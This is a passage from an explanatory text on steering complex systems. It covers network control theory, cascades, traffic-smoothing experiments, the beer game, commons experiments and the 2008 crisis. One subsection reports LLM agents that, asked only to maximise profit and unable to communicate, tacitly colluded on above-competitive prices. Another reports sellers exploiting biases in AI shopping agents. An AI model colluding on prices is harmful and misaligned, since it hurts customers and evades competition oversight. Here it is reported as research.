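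Cowan and colleagues found that one input can control almost any network, but they call this conclusion "neither reasonable nor practical" for real networks and use it to argue that the number of inputs needed is the wrong thing to ask about. They also point out that holding several quantities steady at chosen values takes at least as many independent inputs as quantities. The boiler, for example, must add 1.5 degrees an hour to keep room A at 3 degrees, and that heat would go on warming room B.

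They concede that the original assumption may be reasonable when control has to work faster than the nodes drift. If both rooms take a week to cool and the controller has an hour, the rooms can be treated as perfectly insulated. The number of separate signals an authority needs can therefore depend on its deadline, and in an emergency the authority may lose the differences in timing that it relies on in ordinary years.

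### How much effort control takes

Suppose room A loses 1% of its extra warmth an hour instead of half. The boiler can still leave A at 3 degrees and B at 4, but only by adding 100 degrees in the first hour and removing 96 in the second. Researchers measure effort by squaring the signal at each step and adding the squares. This measure rises from 2² + 2² = 8 to 100² + 96² = 19,216. The system passes the engineer's test in both cases, but in the second case the rooms would become too hot to occupy.

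Yan, Ren and colleagues (2012), in *Controlling complex networks*, derived limits on this effort for networks with a single driver. Steering similar nodes apart takes more effort, and a hub makes the nodes around it more alike, so steering from the best-connected node can take a lot of effort. In their 20-node example, when time was short, the effort needed for the hardest changes grew roughly as the 36th power of the speed required, so halving the time would multiply the effort by about 69 billion.

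Steering a network takes less effort with more drivers. In *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks* (2015), Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues found that the effort for the hardest change grows roughly as e^(*N*/*N*_D). For 100 nodes, that factor is about 10⁴³ with one driver, 22,000 with ten drivers and 7 with fifty. Some changes take little effort even with few drivers, and the number of these that are independent of each other is about the same as the number of drivers. An authority with ten levers can therefore make roughly ten kinds of change with reasonable effort, which helps only if its goals are among them.

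By this measure, the chain of offices takes a lot of effort to control, although it seemed easy earlier. *The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015) reports that the effort rises exponentially with the length of the longest chain a signal must travel, and that most of the real networks tested were controllable in principle but would take enormous effort. It proposes placing extra controllers along the chains, which is another argument for delegation.

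The minimum effort needed to steer a network also falls exponentially as the controller targets the final state of fewer nodes, according to *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks* (2016). *Controlling network dynamics* (2020) reports work in which targeting fewer nodes reduced the effort by several orders of magnitude. Both results are for exact targets at some of the nodes, so a regulator who accepts any value within a range may need even less effort.

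It is unclear how far these results apply to nonlinear systems, in which effects are not proportional to their causes. Liu and colleagues argue that their method gives a sufficient condition for controlling most nonlinear systems, but a later paper, *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks* (2019), rejects the connection. Power grids and banks behave nonlinearly near their limits. For example, a power line that can carry 100 units works at 99 but may shut down at 101.

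### Failures that spread

Buldyrev, Parshani, Paul and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled what happens when two networks need each other. Imagine a power grid whose stations need instructions from a communication network, which in turn needs electricity. Each station has one partner in the other network, and neither works without the other. A cascade then runs like this:

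1. Some power stations fail at random.
2. Stations that lose their connection to the main body of the grid fail too.
3. Every communication node whose partner has failed stops working.
4. Communication nodes that are now cut off from the main body of their own network also stop, and their partners in the grid fail.
5. The failures pass back and forth until no more nodes are lost.

A single random network keeps a large group of connected nodes as long as its nodes have more than one link each on average, while two interdependent random networks need an average of 2.445. If each node starts with four links on average, the single network can lose up to 75% of its nodes at random before it breaks into small pieces, because the surviving nodes then have an average of one link each. The interdependent pair collapses after losing about 39%. Uneven networks, in which a few nodes have most of the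 links, resist random failures better when they stand alone but worse when they depend on each other, because a highly connected node can fail when its poorly connected partner in the other network does.

Interdependent networks also collapse abruptly, whereas the main body of a single network shrinks gradually to nothing as nodes disappear (Dilmoney, Gross and Havlin, 2025, *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks*). At the critical point, each failure early in the cascade causes on average one more. If each failure causes 0.5 others on average, one initial failure leads to a total of 2, counting the first. At 0.9 the total is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. An operator who has seen only small cascades for years may therefore have little idea how near the system is to a large one.

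An authority could use the same arithmetic to prevent a collapse. If backup batteries stopped one in five of the follow-on failures at the critical point, each failure would cause 0.8 others on average, and an initial failure would grow to about 5 in total. Someone would have to require the batteries and check that they worked, but would not need to predict which station would fail.

Links between banks have a similar double effect. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi proved that dense lending between banks makes the system more stable when shocks are small, but spreads the damage once shocks exceed a certain size. When many creditors share a small loss, all of them may survive it, but a large enough loss can bankrupt them all.

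In a simplified example, five banks can each absorb a loss of 10. Bank A suffers a loss, and whatever it cannot absorb falls on the banks that lent to it. They pass on their own excess in the same way, and any loss that no bank can absorb falls on depositors. The table shows how many banks fail.

| Who lends to whom | A loses 35 | A loses 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank lends to every other | 1 | 5 |
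| Each bank lends to one other, in a ring | 3 | 5 |
| A and B lend to each other, the rest only among themselves | 2 | 2 |

If every other bank has lent to A and A loses 35, the other four share the 25 that A cannot absorb. Each loses 6.25 and survives. If A loses 60, each loses 12.5 and all four fail too. Separating A and B from the others would save three banks after the larger loss but cause one extra failure after the smaller one. A regulator would therefore need some idea of future shocks to choose a pattern of lending. It could instead require every bank to hold enough capital to absorb 15. In the fully connected system, only A would then fail in either case. Holding capital costs money, but the regulator wouldn't have to predict which bank will get into trouble.

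### Parts that anticipate the controller

Even a perfectly calculated driver count can be wrong if the map of the network is incomplete. The calculation requires knowing which arrows exist, but not how strong they are. Liu and Barabási note that existing maps cover less than 20% of the potential interactions between human proteins. Defra's map of Britain's food supply is also too poor for such a calculation.

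More seriously, these models leave out the way people change their behavior when someone tries to control them. The boiler example does not include people who open a window because they expect more heat. In the equation, the controller chooses the signals *u*, and the matrix *A*, which describes how the nodes influence one another, stays the same. In a complex adaptive system, people respond to the controller, so *A* depends partly on *u*. Liu and Barabási list the control of adaptive networks among the subjects for future work.

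Suppose the regulator's rule leaves each of the five banks able to absorb a loss of 15, and the banks come to believe that the government will rescue them. They look for ways around the rule, perhaps by moving risky loans to companies it does not cover, until each can really absorb only 10, while their reports still show 15. A loss of 60 at one bank now brings down all five, although the regulator's model predicts one failure. The model's arithmetic is correct, but its prediction is wrong because the regulator's own promise of a rescue changed how the banks behave.

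Companies can also change the network. If an authority published a list of the firms it meant to use as drivers, their owners could transfer assets to firms that were not on it. The authority would then need a new map of the network, which the owners could also study. A water bath does not rearrange itself to avoid control by a thermostat, so engineering successes are limited evidence about governing people.

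Expectations can also let an institution control a system with less effort than the models predict. Shoppers who expect a shortage tomorrow will buy extra today and help to empty the shelves. If a supermarket announces a delivery for the next morning and shoppers believe it, many will buy their usual amount, so the announcement will keep bread on the shelves even before the delivery arrives. A model without expectations would count only the delivery as effort. It would also miss that if the delivery fails to arrive, the next announcement will persuade fewer people.

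## Laboratory experiments on steering groups, markets and traffic

Participants in an experiment respond to the controller and to one another, which the network models leave out. Researchers can also change one thing at a time, such as who may fine whom, which nobody can do with a national economy.

### Traffic jams with no obstacle

In 2008 the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and his colleagues put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres long and asked the drivers to keep a steady 30 km/h. According to *An accident?* (2008), an account from the Institute of Physics, traffic flowed freely at first, but small changes in speed travelled back from car to car and grew until some cars briefly stood still. The track had no junction or accident to explain the jam, which emerged even though every driver was trying to keep moving.

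Such a wave can grow because a driver takes a moment to notice that the car ahead is slowing, and then has to brake harder to make up for the delay. If each driver slows by 10% more than the driver ahead, a drop of 1 km/h becomes a drop of about 7.4 km/h after 21 more cars, almost a full lap.

Sugiyama's group later varied the number of cars on a 314-metre indoor track, with 52 students taking turns to drive. Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) report in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* that traffic flowed freely with up to 25 cars, was sometimes free and sometimes jammed with 28 to 30, and jammed with 32 to 34. A road authority could therefore prevent jams by limiting how many cars enter a road, without influencing how anyone drives.

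However, the safe number of cars depends on the drivers. On the first day of the experiment, speeds did not become more uneven even with 40 cars on the track. The researchers thought the drivers had been extremely cautious, and left all of that day's sessions except the warm-ups out of their main analysis. This is reasonable for studying ordinary driving, but the threshold they found applies to one group of students on one day. An authority that relied on it might turn away cars that a road with cautious drivers could have carried.

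### One controlled car

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested whether one car could smooth out stop-and-go traffic. They put 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane ring 260 metres long. They told the drivers, who were university employees, to drive as if in rush hour and to catch up whenever a gap opened, which kept them from smoothing the traffic themselves. Once a wave had lasted at least 45 seconds, one car began to hold a steady speed close to the average for the ring, slowing only when safety required. When the other cars sped up, a gap opened in front of it, which gave it room to keep moving when they slowed again.

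The table compares traffic when the wave first appeared with traffic during the best period of control in each of the three runs. The spread is the standard deviation of the cars' speeds.

| How the car chose its speed | Spread of speeds | Fuel use | Cars passing per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, with a target from outside | −80.8% | −42.5% | +14.1% |
| Trained human driver, with a target from outside | −49.5% | −22.1% | +9.8% |
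| Automatic, using only its own measurements | −54.7% | −28.1% | −2.5% |

Judging the controller by its best period overstates how well it worked. In the first run, a target of 7.5 metres per second worked best. When the researchers raised it to 8, the target exceeded the speed of the traffic and the wave came back, although it was weaker than before. An authority with an effective means of control could fail in the same way if it misjudged the average speed. The third controller needed no observer because it estimated the average from the car's own speed over the previous 38 seconds, but it smoothed the traffic less well than the first controller.

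In the first two runs, the wave also returned after the controlled car went back to ordinary driving. This is good evidence that the car had stopped the wave. It also means that the effect was temporary, since the other drivers still reacted to each other as they had before.

The growth figures above show why one controlled car can be enough to shrink a wave. On each lap, the wave passes 21 ordinary drivers, who together make it 7.4 times as large. If the controlled car then cuts it to less than 1/7.4 (about 14%) of that size, the wave shrinks with every lap. The controller limits how much the other cars' speeds vary while leaving each driver to choose their own speed and when to brake.

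The controlled car can damp waves more easily on the ring than it could on a motorway, because the same wave keeps coming back to it and nobody can overtake. Each run also lasted only seven to ten minutes. Stern and colleagues point out that on a road with several lanes, a large gap may tempt other drivers to change lanes, which could set off new waves.

### The Nashville motorway test

In November 2022, CIRCLES, a consortium of universities, carmakers and Tennessee's transport department, tested the idea on a real motorway, Interstate 24 near Nashville. It ran 100 cars with modified cruise control through rush hour on five mornings (Temple University, 2023). About 300 cameras tracked every vehicle on a four-mile stretch of the road.

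Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, analysed how one of these cars affected one wave. A central computer could suggest a target speed based on traffic further ahead. The car's own computer calculated three accelerations: one that was safe even if the car in front braked as hard as possible, one that moved the car towards its target speed, and one that anticipated the car in front. It used the lowest of the three, so the central computer could never make the car drive less safely. If the connection failed, the car could still estimate a target speed from the traffic around it.

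The researchers compared the variance of speed among cars up to 1,400 metres ahead of the controlled car with the variance among cars behind it. The variance was 52% lower among cars up to 400 metres behind, 22% lower up to 1,000 metres and 11% lower up to 1,200 metres. Among cars up to 1,400 metres behind, it was 5% higher than among those ahead.

One would expect this fading on an open road, where a wave does not return to the controlled car. If the car cuts a wave to 10% of its size and each driver behind amplifies it by 10%, the wave is back to full size after about 24 cars. More controlled cars could damp the wave again before then, but they were expected to make up only 1 to 3% of the traffic, or about one in every 30 to 100 cars.

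The evidence from this car is also limited because the run lasted 40 minutes and the traffic ahead of the car may have differed from the traffic behind it for reasons unrelated to the controller. Hayat and colleagues partly address the second problem by showing that in another lane, with no controlled car, the wave continued through the whole stretch. The radar also sometimes lost the car in front, and a controller that treated conditions as unchanged could fall too far behind for the radar to detect that car again. The designers programmed the controller to treat the gap as slowly growing, so that the car would speed up until the radar detected the car in front.

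The effect of the whole fleet is less clear. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025) reports energy savings of 15 to 20% around the controlled cars, while the project's goal was at least 10%. Nobody measured the fuel used by every passing car, so such figures rely on models that calculate fuel use from speed, acceleration and gradient, as *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) explains. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found savings of more than 15% in a simulation where 4% of the cars were controlled, but the simulation had only one lane, and the figure comes from recorded journeys with many waves.

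*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) covers far more traffic, with over 500,000 journeys recorded on the same motorway over 40 days. It estimates how much lower emissions would have been if each vehicle had driven more smoothly. The paper leaves the question of how much of this possible reduction controlled cars can deliver to further field tests.

### Small changes in demand and large swings in orders

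In a supply chain, the delay between acting and seeing the result is weeks rather than seconds. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), John Sterman studied the effects of this delay with the beer game, in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, they fill the orders they receive and decide how much to order from the next player up the chain. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case owed but not delivered costs $1. The team tries to keep its total cost down. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players may not talk.

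In the game, customers buy four cases a week for the first few weeks and eight a week after that. In the 11 games Sterman analysed, with 44 players in total, the retailer's largest weekly order averaged about 15 cases and the factory's about 32, although customers never bought more than eight. Teams spent roughly ten times as much as they would have under a good ordering rule.

The table shows how the delay does this, using a hypothetical wholesaler who aims to keep 12 cases in stock and receives each order four weeks after placing it. Her customers have just increased their orders from four cases a week to eight. Each week, she orders the eight cases she has sold plus whatever she needs to bring her stock back to 12. A minus sign in the table means she owes cases to her customers.

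| Week | Delivered | Stock afterwards | Ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | −4 | 24 |
| 5 | 12 | 0 | 20 |
| 6 | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| 7 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 8 | 24 | 36 | 0 |
| 9 | 20 | 48 | 0 |
| 10 | 12 | 52 | 0 |

The wholesaler orders the same missing cases repeatedly because her rule does not count cases already on their way as stock, though it looks sensible in any single week. She needs 16 extra cases in all but orders 56. Her supplier sees orders jump to 24 and then stop, and cannot tell that customers are buying a steady eight cases a week.

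Sterman found that real players behaved much like this. He fitted an ordering rule to their decisions and estimated that they took account of only about a third of the goods they had ordered but not yet received. Many blamed the customers and guessed that demand had risen and fallen as their own orders had.

Sharing information reduces the swings in orders but does not eliminate them. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information* (2006), Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue let every player see the stock held all along the chain. Orders swung less, especially at the end furthest from the customers, but players still gave too little weight to goods on the way. In *Order Stability in Supply Chains* (2014), Croson, Donohue, Elena Katok and Sterman told every player that demand would be constant, and some instability remained. The researchers suggest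 that players ordered extra to protect themselves because they could not be sure how their partners would order. Holding more stock reduced the swings, as Ashby's account of buffers would suggest.

In the beer game, therefore, a central authority could do better than the people on the spot. A head office that placed all four orders could use one simple rule and would not have to guess what its partners intended. It would need to know what has been ordered but not yet delivered, which a computer can record. But the game leaves out most of what Hayek thought a planner would miss, since it has only one product and the players cannot discover a better one.

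### Talk, fines and elected monitors

The beer game's players all want the same thing, but each user of a fishery or a shared pasture does better by taking more than the group would like. Elinor Ostrom had studied real communities that kept themselves from ruining such resources, although the usual argument for an outside authority is that users cannot do this. With James Walker and Roy Gardner, she tested in the laboratory what made this restraint possible. *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992) reports the results.

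Eight students each received tokens in every round. They could put a token in a private account, which paid a fixed 5 units, or in a shared resource. If the group put *X* tokens in the resource, each of those tokens paid 23 − 0.25*X*. The group's gain over the private account was therefore *X*(18 − 0.25*X*), which peaks at 324 units when *X* is 36.

Suppose the group has put 36 tokens into the resource, an average of 4.5 each. A student who moves one more token into the resource gains about 7.6 units, while the other seven together lose about 7.9. If every student thinks only of her own earnings, each puts in 8 tokens. The group then puts in 64 tokens and gains 128 units, about 39% of the maximum.

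The table shows what groups earned, as a share of the maximum gain, when each student had 25 tokens per round. The last column subtracts what students spent on fining each other and what they lost in fines.

| Rules | Before fines and fees | After fines and fees |
|---|---|---|
| No talk and no fines | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Fines without talk | 37% | 9% |
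| Talk once, with fines imposed by the researchers | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once, with fines the group chose to adopt | 93% | 90% |

Discussion helped even though nobody could enforce a promise. Students used it to work out a good total and agree on shares, and some scolded those who broke the agreement. Fines alone reduced overuse but cost so much that the group ended up worse off than with no rules. A student fined without any discussion may not know what she did wrong, and may simply fine someone back.

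The last row is the most hopeful result, but the researchers did not randomly assign groups to adopt fines, so those that did may have been more cooperative to begin with. Groups that could have adopted fines and declined earned 56%, about the same as groups that talked once.

The students who fined each other all had the same power to punish, but governments usually give that power to one person or office. Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman tested this arrangement in *Centralized Sanctioning and Legitimate Authority Promote Cooperation in Humans* (2011), using a game with 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives. Each farmer could keep money or contribute to a fund that benefited the whole group, and a single monitor could penalise those who gave little. The monitor was elected by the farmers in some groups and chosen by lottery in others.

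Farmers contributed more when there was a monitor, and more still when the monitor was elected rather than chosen by lottery. An election can have this effect by selecting better monitors or by making people more willing to obey the monitor. Baldassarri and Grossman favour the second explanation. If they are right, an institution with the same formal power has more control when people regard it as legitimate. Ashby's law does not include this effect, because it covers the number of responses available to the controller but not whether people accept them.

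The farmers belonged to working cooperatives, so they were more like the members of a real institution than student groups are. But the monitor saw exactly what each farmer gave. A tax office has to find out what people owe, and this can be harder with those who owe the most because they often have the best accountants.

### Groups of AI agents

Researchers now run similar experiments with language models, the systems behind chatbots, as agents that make repeated choices. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli studied how a group comes to share a convention. They paired agents at random and had each choose a name from a list. A pair scored points if the names matched and lost points if they did not. Each agent had a record of its own recent rounds but no information about the rest of the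 group, which had between 24 and 200 members.

The groups settled on a single name without a leader. They also favoured some names over others, even when agents choosing alone showed no preference. Testing agents one at a time would therefore not have revealed what the group would do, which matters to an institution that checks AI systems individually before allowing their use.

The researchers then added agents that always gave a different name. Once this committed minority was large enough, the rest of the group switched to its choice. The size needed varied with the model and with the convention already in place. Experiments with people have put the threshold at about 25%, which would be 6 agents in a group of 24. Ashery and colleagues also cite studies of real social change with figures from 0.3% to 40%.

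Steering a group with a committed minority takes few resources, since it requires neither the power to punish nor knowledge of who meets whom. But anyone can use this method, so an authority that added a few agents to correct a harmful convention would have to worry about someone else adding a few to restore it. Because the threshold varies more than a hundredfold, nobody could know in advance how many agents would be enough. Agents in the naming game also have no reason to prefer one name to another, so changing their convention is probably easier than changing a practice that makes someone money.

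In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of agents set prices for competing firms over several hundred rounds. The agents saw earlier prices and profits but could not message each other. The researchers instructed them to pursue long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents soon settled on prices above the competitive level.

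In a standard version of the market they used, a product costs 1 to make. Two competing firms would each charge about 1.47, while a single owner of both would charge about 1.92. The table gives each firm's profit per 100 potential customers.

| Prices | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |

If A undercuts B while B still charges 1.92, A can earn about 41. But if B responds with a price war that brings both prices down to 1.47, A gains 7 for one round and then loses 12 in every later round. Fear of a price war can keep prices high without an agreement. Fish and colleagues found signs of this fear in the agents' written plans.

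They also found that small, seemingly harmless changes in the instructions made a large difference to prices. A firm's owner can therefore influence the outcome, perhaps without realising it. A competition authority has a harder task, because it usually looks for an agreement and there is none here. It could instead restrict the instructions or watch the prices, but it would then need a good estimate of the competitive price. The researchers could calculate that price only because they had designed the market.

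Newer work finds the same problem between firms that are not rivals. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a result by Affonso (2026), in which online platforms and the sellers on them independently learned complementary strategies that exploited biases in the AI agents that shop for customers. For example, if a shopping agent tends to pick the first item on a page, a platform gains by selling the first place and a seller gains by buying it and charging more. Customers lose, although nobody agreed to harm them. An investigator who looked only at dealings between competing sellers would miss this.

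### What changes outside the laboratory

Traffic is the only subject here in which researchers tested much the same method on a closed track and then on a public road. In the best run on the ring, the standard deviation of speeds fell by 81%. The Nashville figure of 52% is for variance, equivalent to a fall of about 31% in standard deviation, and it applies only to the first 400 metres behind the car. The comparison is rough because the controllers and measurements differed, but it suggests that an institution should expect a method to work considerably less well in practice than in the laboratory.

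This is partly because the researchers controlled everything else. Stern's team chose the drivers, told them how to behave and could stop all the cars with an air horn. Ostrom and her colleagues set the fines and made sure students paid them. No participant could leave for another track or move tokens to a resource with weaker rules. The experiments therefore test how well a means of control works once someone has it, but provide little evidence about how an institution would obtain it against opposition.

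Short experiments also give people little time to learn how to exploit the controller. Drivers on the ring could do nothing about the gap in front of the controlled car, but in Nashville other drivers could pull into it, and a close cut-in could switch the controller off. Those drivers did not know the car was part of an experiment, but regular commuters might learn to recognise a car that always leaves space. A small fine may deter a student in an hour-long experiment, while a company facing a large fine every year has reason to hire lawyers or lobby for a weaker rule.

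Laboratory conditions, including low stakes, can make control look harder than it is. A beer game player has an hour's experience and no staff, and loses almost nothing by ordering badly. A real wholesaler can employ someone to track deliveries, and will remember the last time the warehouse overflowed. Sterman's players included business executives, which makes inexperience a weaker explanation, but they also played only for an afternoon. People in long-standing institutions can also build up trust that laboratory strangers lack, and Ostrom's results suggest that this could make their rules easier to enforce.

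The goals in these experiments were also modest. The controlled car did not have to get each driver to work on time, and a group sharing a resource only had to keep its total near 36. Success at such tasks is evidence that an authority can keep some systems within bounds, under favourable conditions and with continuing effort, but not that it could direct them in detail.

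## Financial crises and the authorities that tried to contain them

Unlike participants in the laboratory experiments, banks can move money to markets with looser rules, and they often gain by doing so. But financial authorities also have stronger tools than any experimenter, since a central bank can create money and a regulator can close a market.

### From bad mortgages to a run on lenders

In the years before 2007, American lenders made mortgages that many borrowers could not repay, and sold them to firms that bundled them into securities. Credit rating agencies rated many of these securities as very safe. One agency, Moody's, later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the January 2011 report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis.

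Falling house prices alone do not explain what followed. *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, 2011), a dissent from the report by three commissioners, points out that even larger losses of wealth had not brought down the financial system before. This time the losses fell on firms with very little capital, which is a firm's own money that can absorb losses. If a firm has $35 of assets for every $1 of capital, a 3% fall in the value of those assets wipes out its capital.

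Many of these firms also depended on loans that they had to renew every night. At the end of 2007, the investment bank Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of capital and was borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight. Suppose a firm has assets of 100 and capital of 3, and its lenders ask for 20 back. If it can sell assets quickly only at 10% below the usual price, it has to sell 22.2 worth of them to raise 20. It loses 2.2 of its 3 in capital, even though nothing has changed about its mortgages. This makes it hard to tell afterwards whether a failed firm was sound before the run. The former heads of several such firms told the Commission that their firms had been sound, but Hennessey and colleagues found this highly unpersuasive, given how much the firms had already lost.

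Bear Stearns used up almost all its ready cash in four days in March 2008. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lent $29 billion against Bear Stearns's mortgage assets so that JPMorgan would buy the firm, according to a staff report by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010). Lehman Brothers, which was about twice as large and held roughly $80 billion of real estate assets, could not find a buyer and filed for bankruptcy on 15 September.

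Lehman had borrowed from the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that investors used much like a bank account. The fund held almost $800 million of Lehman's commercial paper, or short-term IOUs, only about 1.3% of its assets. But investors who withdrew early got all their money back and left the loss to the others. If half of them withdrew, the rest would lose about 2.6%, so even a small loss gave everyone a reason to withdraw quickly. Within a week, investors took $300 billion out of funds of this type, which then stopped buying commercial paper from other companies. According to Crane Data, Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, used this chain of events to explain how Lehman was connected to General Motors.

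The insurer AIG came under pressure at the same time. It had sold credit default swaps on $79 billion of mortgage securities without setting aside any reserves. These contracts pay out if a security loses its value. They also required AIG to post more collateral if its own credit rating fell, which was when it would be least able to do so. By September it had to post more than $30 billion in collateral.

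Some firms failed together because they had all bet on housing, not because failure spread from one to another as in the network models. Hennessey and colleagues distinguish this kind of common shock from contagion. Limiting what banks lend one another would do little about a common shock. A regulator would instead have to notice that firms are all making the same bet.

### What each supervisor could see

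The United States had many financial supervisors, and each saw only part of this chain.

| Part of the chain | Supervisor | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage lending | The Fed, other federal agencies and the states | The Fed could set lending standards but did not; two other agencies blocked states from curbing abuses |
| Investment banks | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Its programme for supervising whole firms was voluntary |
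| AIG's parent company | Office of Thrift Supervision | Its main business was savings banks |
| AIG's insurance companies | The states | Federal law barred them from regulating the swaps |
| Privately traded derivatives, including swaps | Nobody in particular | A law of 2000 banned federal and state regulation |

The Office of Thrift Supervision supervised AIG, which had more than $1 trillion of assets, because AIG owned a savings bank with $1.1 billion. In August 2008, the office told the New York Fed that it was "generally comfortable" with AIG's access to cash, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The New York Fed disagreed, but the Fed did not supervise AIG. The Office of Thrift Supervision (2010) later pointed out that AIG had been running its swaps business long before the office became its supervisor in 2000. By 2008, however, the office had had eight years to find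 out what that business was doing.

AIG's senior managers did not know the terms of the firm's credit default swaps. A month before Lehman's bankruptcy, the New York Fed was still asking what risks the firm faced from its more than 900,000 derivatives contracts. In the summer of 2007, Fed chairman Ben Bernanke and Treasury secretary Henry Paulson had said they expected the mortgage trouble to stay contained, a forecast that was reasonable only if they could not see who held the losses.

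### Whether supervision could have prevented it

The Commission's majority nevertheless concluded that regulators could have prevented the crisis. "They had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it," it wrote. Its main example is mortgage standards, which only the Fed could have set for the whole country. According to Worth's *Lessons from the Fall*, Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman until 2006, told the Commission that regulators cannot predict when a crisis will happen. But regulators can require lenders to check a borrower's income without knowing when house prices will fall.

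Hennessey and colleagues object that the majority paid too little attention to other countries. Banks failed or needed rescue in Britain, Germany, Iceland, Spain and several other countries, some of which had much stricter supervision than the United States. Spain and Britain had housing bubbles with very different mortgage systems. The dissenters therefore emphasise causes common to both continents, chiefly cheap credit from abroad and managers who took similar risks with too little capital.

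This is a strong argument against blaming one American agency or one chairman's faith in markets, but a much weaker one that regulation could not have worked. Banks on both continents operated under similar international capital rules, which the dissenters count among the causes. If every country sets a limit too loosely, we should expect failures in many countries. Canada, which generally capped a bank's total assets at 20 times its capital, had no bank failures, although its mortgage market also differed in other ways.

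The majority and the dissenters even disagree about what powers regulators had. The majority thinks the SEC could have made the investment banks hold more capital. The dissenters reply that no regulator could force them to, because the SEC's programme was voluntary. But the banks had joined partly to avoid separate supervision under European law, so the SEC probably had more leverage than the word "voluntary" suggests.

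A fourth dissenter, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy, including the role of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that bought and guaranteed mortgages. The majority found that, among loans to borrowers with low credit scores, about 6% of those the two companies had financed were seriously overdue at the end of 2008, compared with 28% of those in securities issued by private firms. The companies made the crisis worse and were very expensive to rescue, but these figures make it hard to argue that they were its main cause.

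Lehman's failure raises the question of whether the authorities were unable or unwilling to rescue it. Hennessey and colleagues believe that they were unable. The Fed could lend only against adequate collateral, its lawyers testified that Lehman did not have enough, and the likeliest buyer, the British bank Barclays, could not get the approvals it needed in time. Yet a week after the bankruptcy, Bernanke told Congress that the Fed and Treasury had declined to commit public money because they judged that investors had had time to prepare. The economist Laurence Ball examined Lehman's finances in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018) and concluded that the firm did have enough collateral for a loan.

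The answer depends on what hard-to-sell property was worth on one weekend, which may never be settled. Bernanke also said later that the authorities would have saved Lehman if Congress had already passed the rescue law it passed in October. So even by his account, Congress could remove the limit, and it did so within three weeks.

### What the rescues achieved

On 16 September 2008, the Fed lent AIG $85 billion, and the government took a 79.9% stake in the company. By May 2010, the government had $132.4 billion invested in AIG. AIG used about $80 billion of the rescue money to pay more than twenty banks and other firms in full. This stopped its default from spreading, but firms that had relied on a reckless insurer lost nothing.

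In October, the Treasury began to buy shares in banks, starting with $125 billion for nine of the largest. The programme eventually put $204.9 billion into 707 institutions and had received $226.8 billion back by September 2021, according to the GAO, which audits the federal government. A private investor would have charged more for the risk that taxpayers bore, so the profit does not show that the programme worked. Other agencies were guaranteeing bank debt and deposits at the time, so nobody can measure exactly what the share purchases contributed.

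European banks needed dollars too, because many had borrowed dollars to buy American securities. The Fed could not judge the soundness of every bank in Frankfurt or Zurich, so it opened swap lines with foreign central banks. It gave each central bank dollars in exchange for that bank's currency, and the two later reversed the exchange. The foreign central bank lent the dollars to its own banks and bore the loss if they failed to repay. The Federal Reserve's *Central Bank Liquidity Swap Lines* reports that the Fed authorised lines with 14 central banks, all of which met their obligations. The chapter *This Time Is Different* puts the amount at nearly $600 billion.

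The swap lines dealt with Hayek's problem of scattered knowledge by leaving the lending decisions to people who knew the borrowers. They also raised political fears, described by Bordo, Humpage and Schwartz, that the Fed was getting around Congress's control of public spending. The Fed used the lines again in the pandemic, when the amount outstanding peaked at $449 billion in May 2020, as Exante Data's *Fed swap lines during the 2020 global pandemic* shows.

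By early 2009, the authorities had halted the run on the financial system, but they had started late and could not control what happened to the economy afterwards. The recession continued, and the United States lost more than 700,000 jobs a month that winter.

### The flash crash and a five-second pause

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32, a fund manager started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4 billion. The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The CFTC and SEC, which regulate the futures and securities markets, published the official reconstruction of the events in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010).

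For about nine minutes, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the selling. Over the next three minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, they sold what they had bought, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. They then traded contracts back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under the 9% rule, those trades alone would have required the program to sell about 2,400 more contracts. Whoever designed the program had assumed that high volume meant there were many buyers, but most buyers had left.

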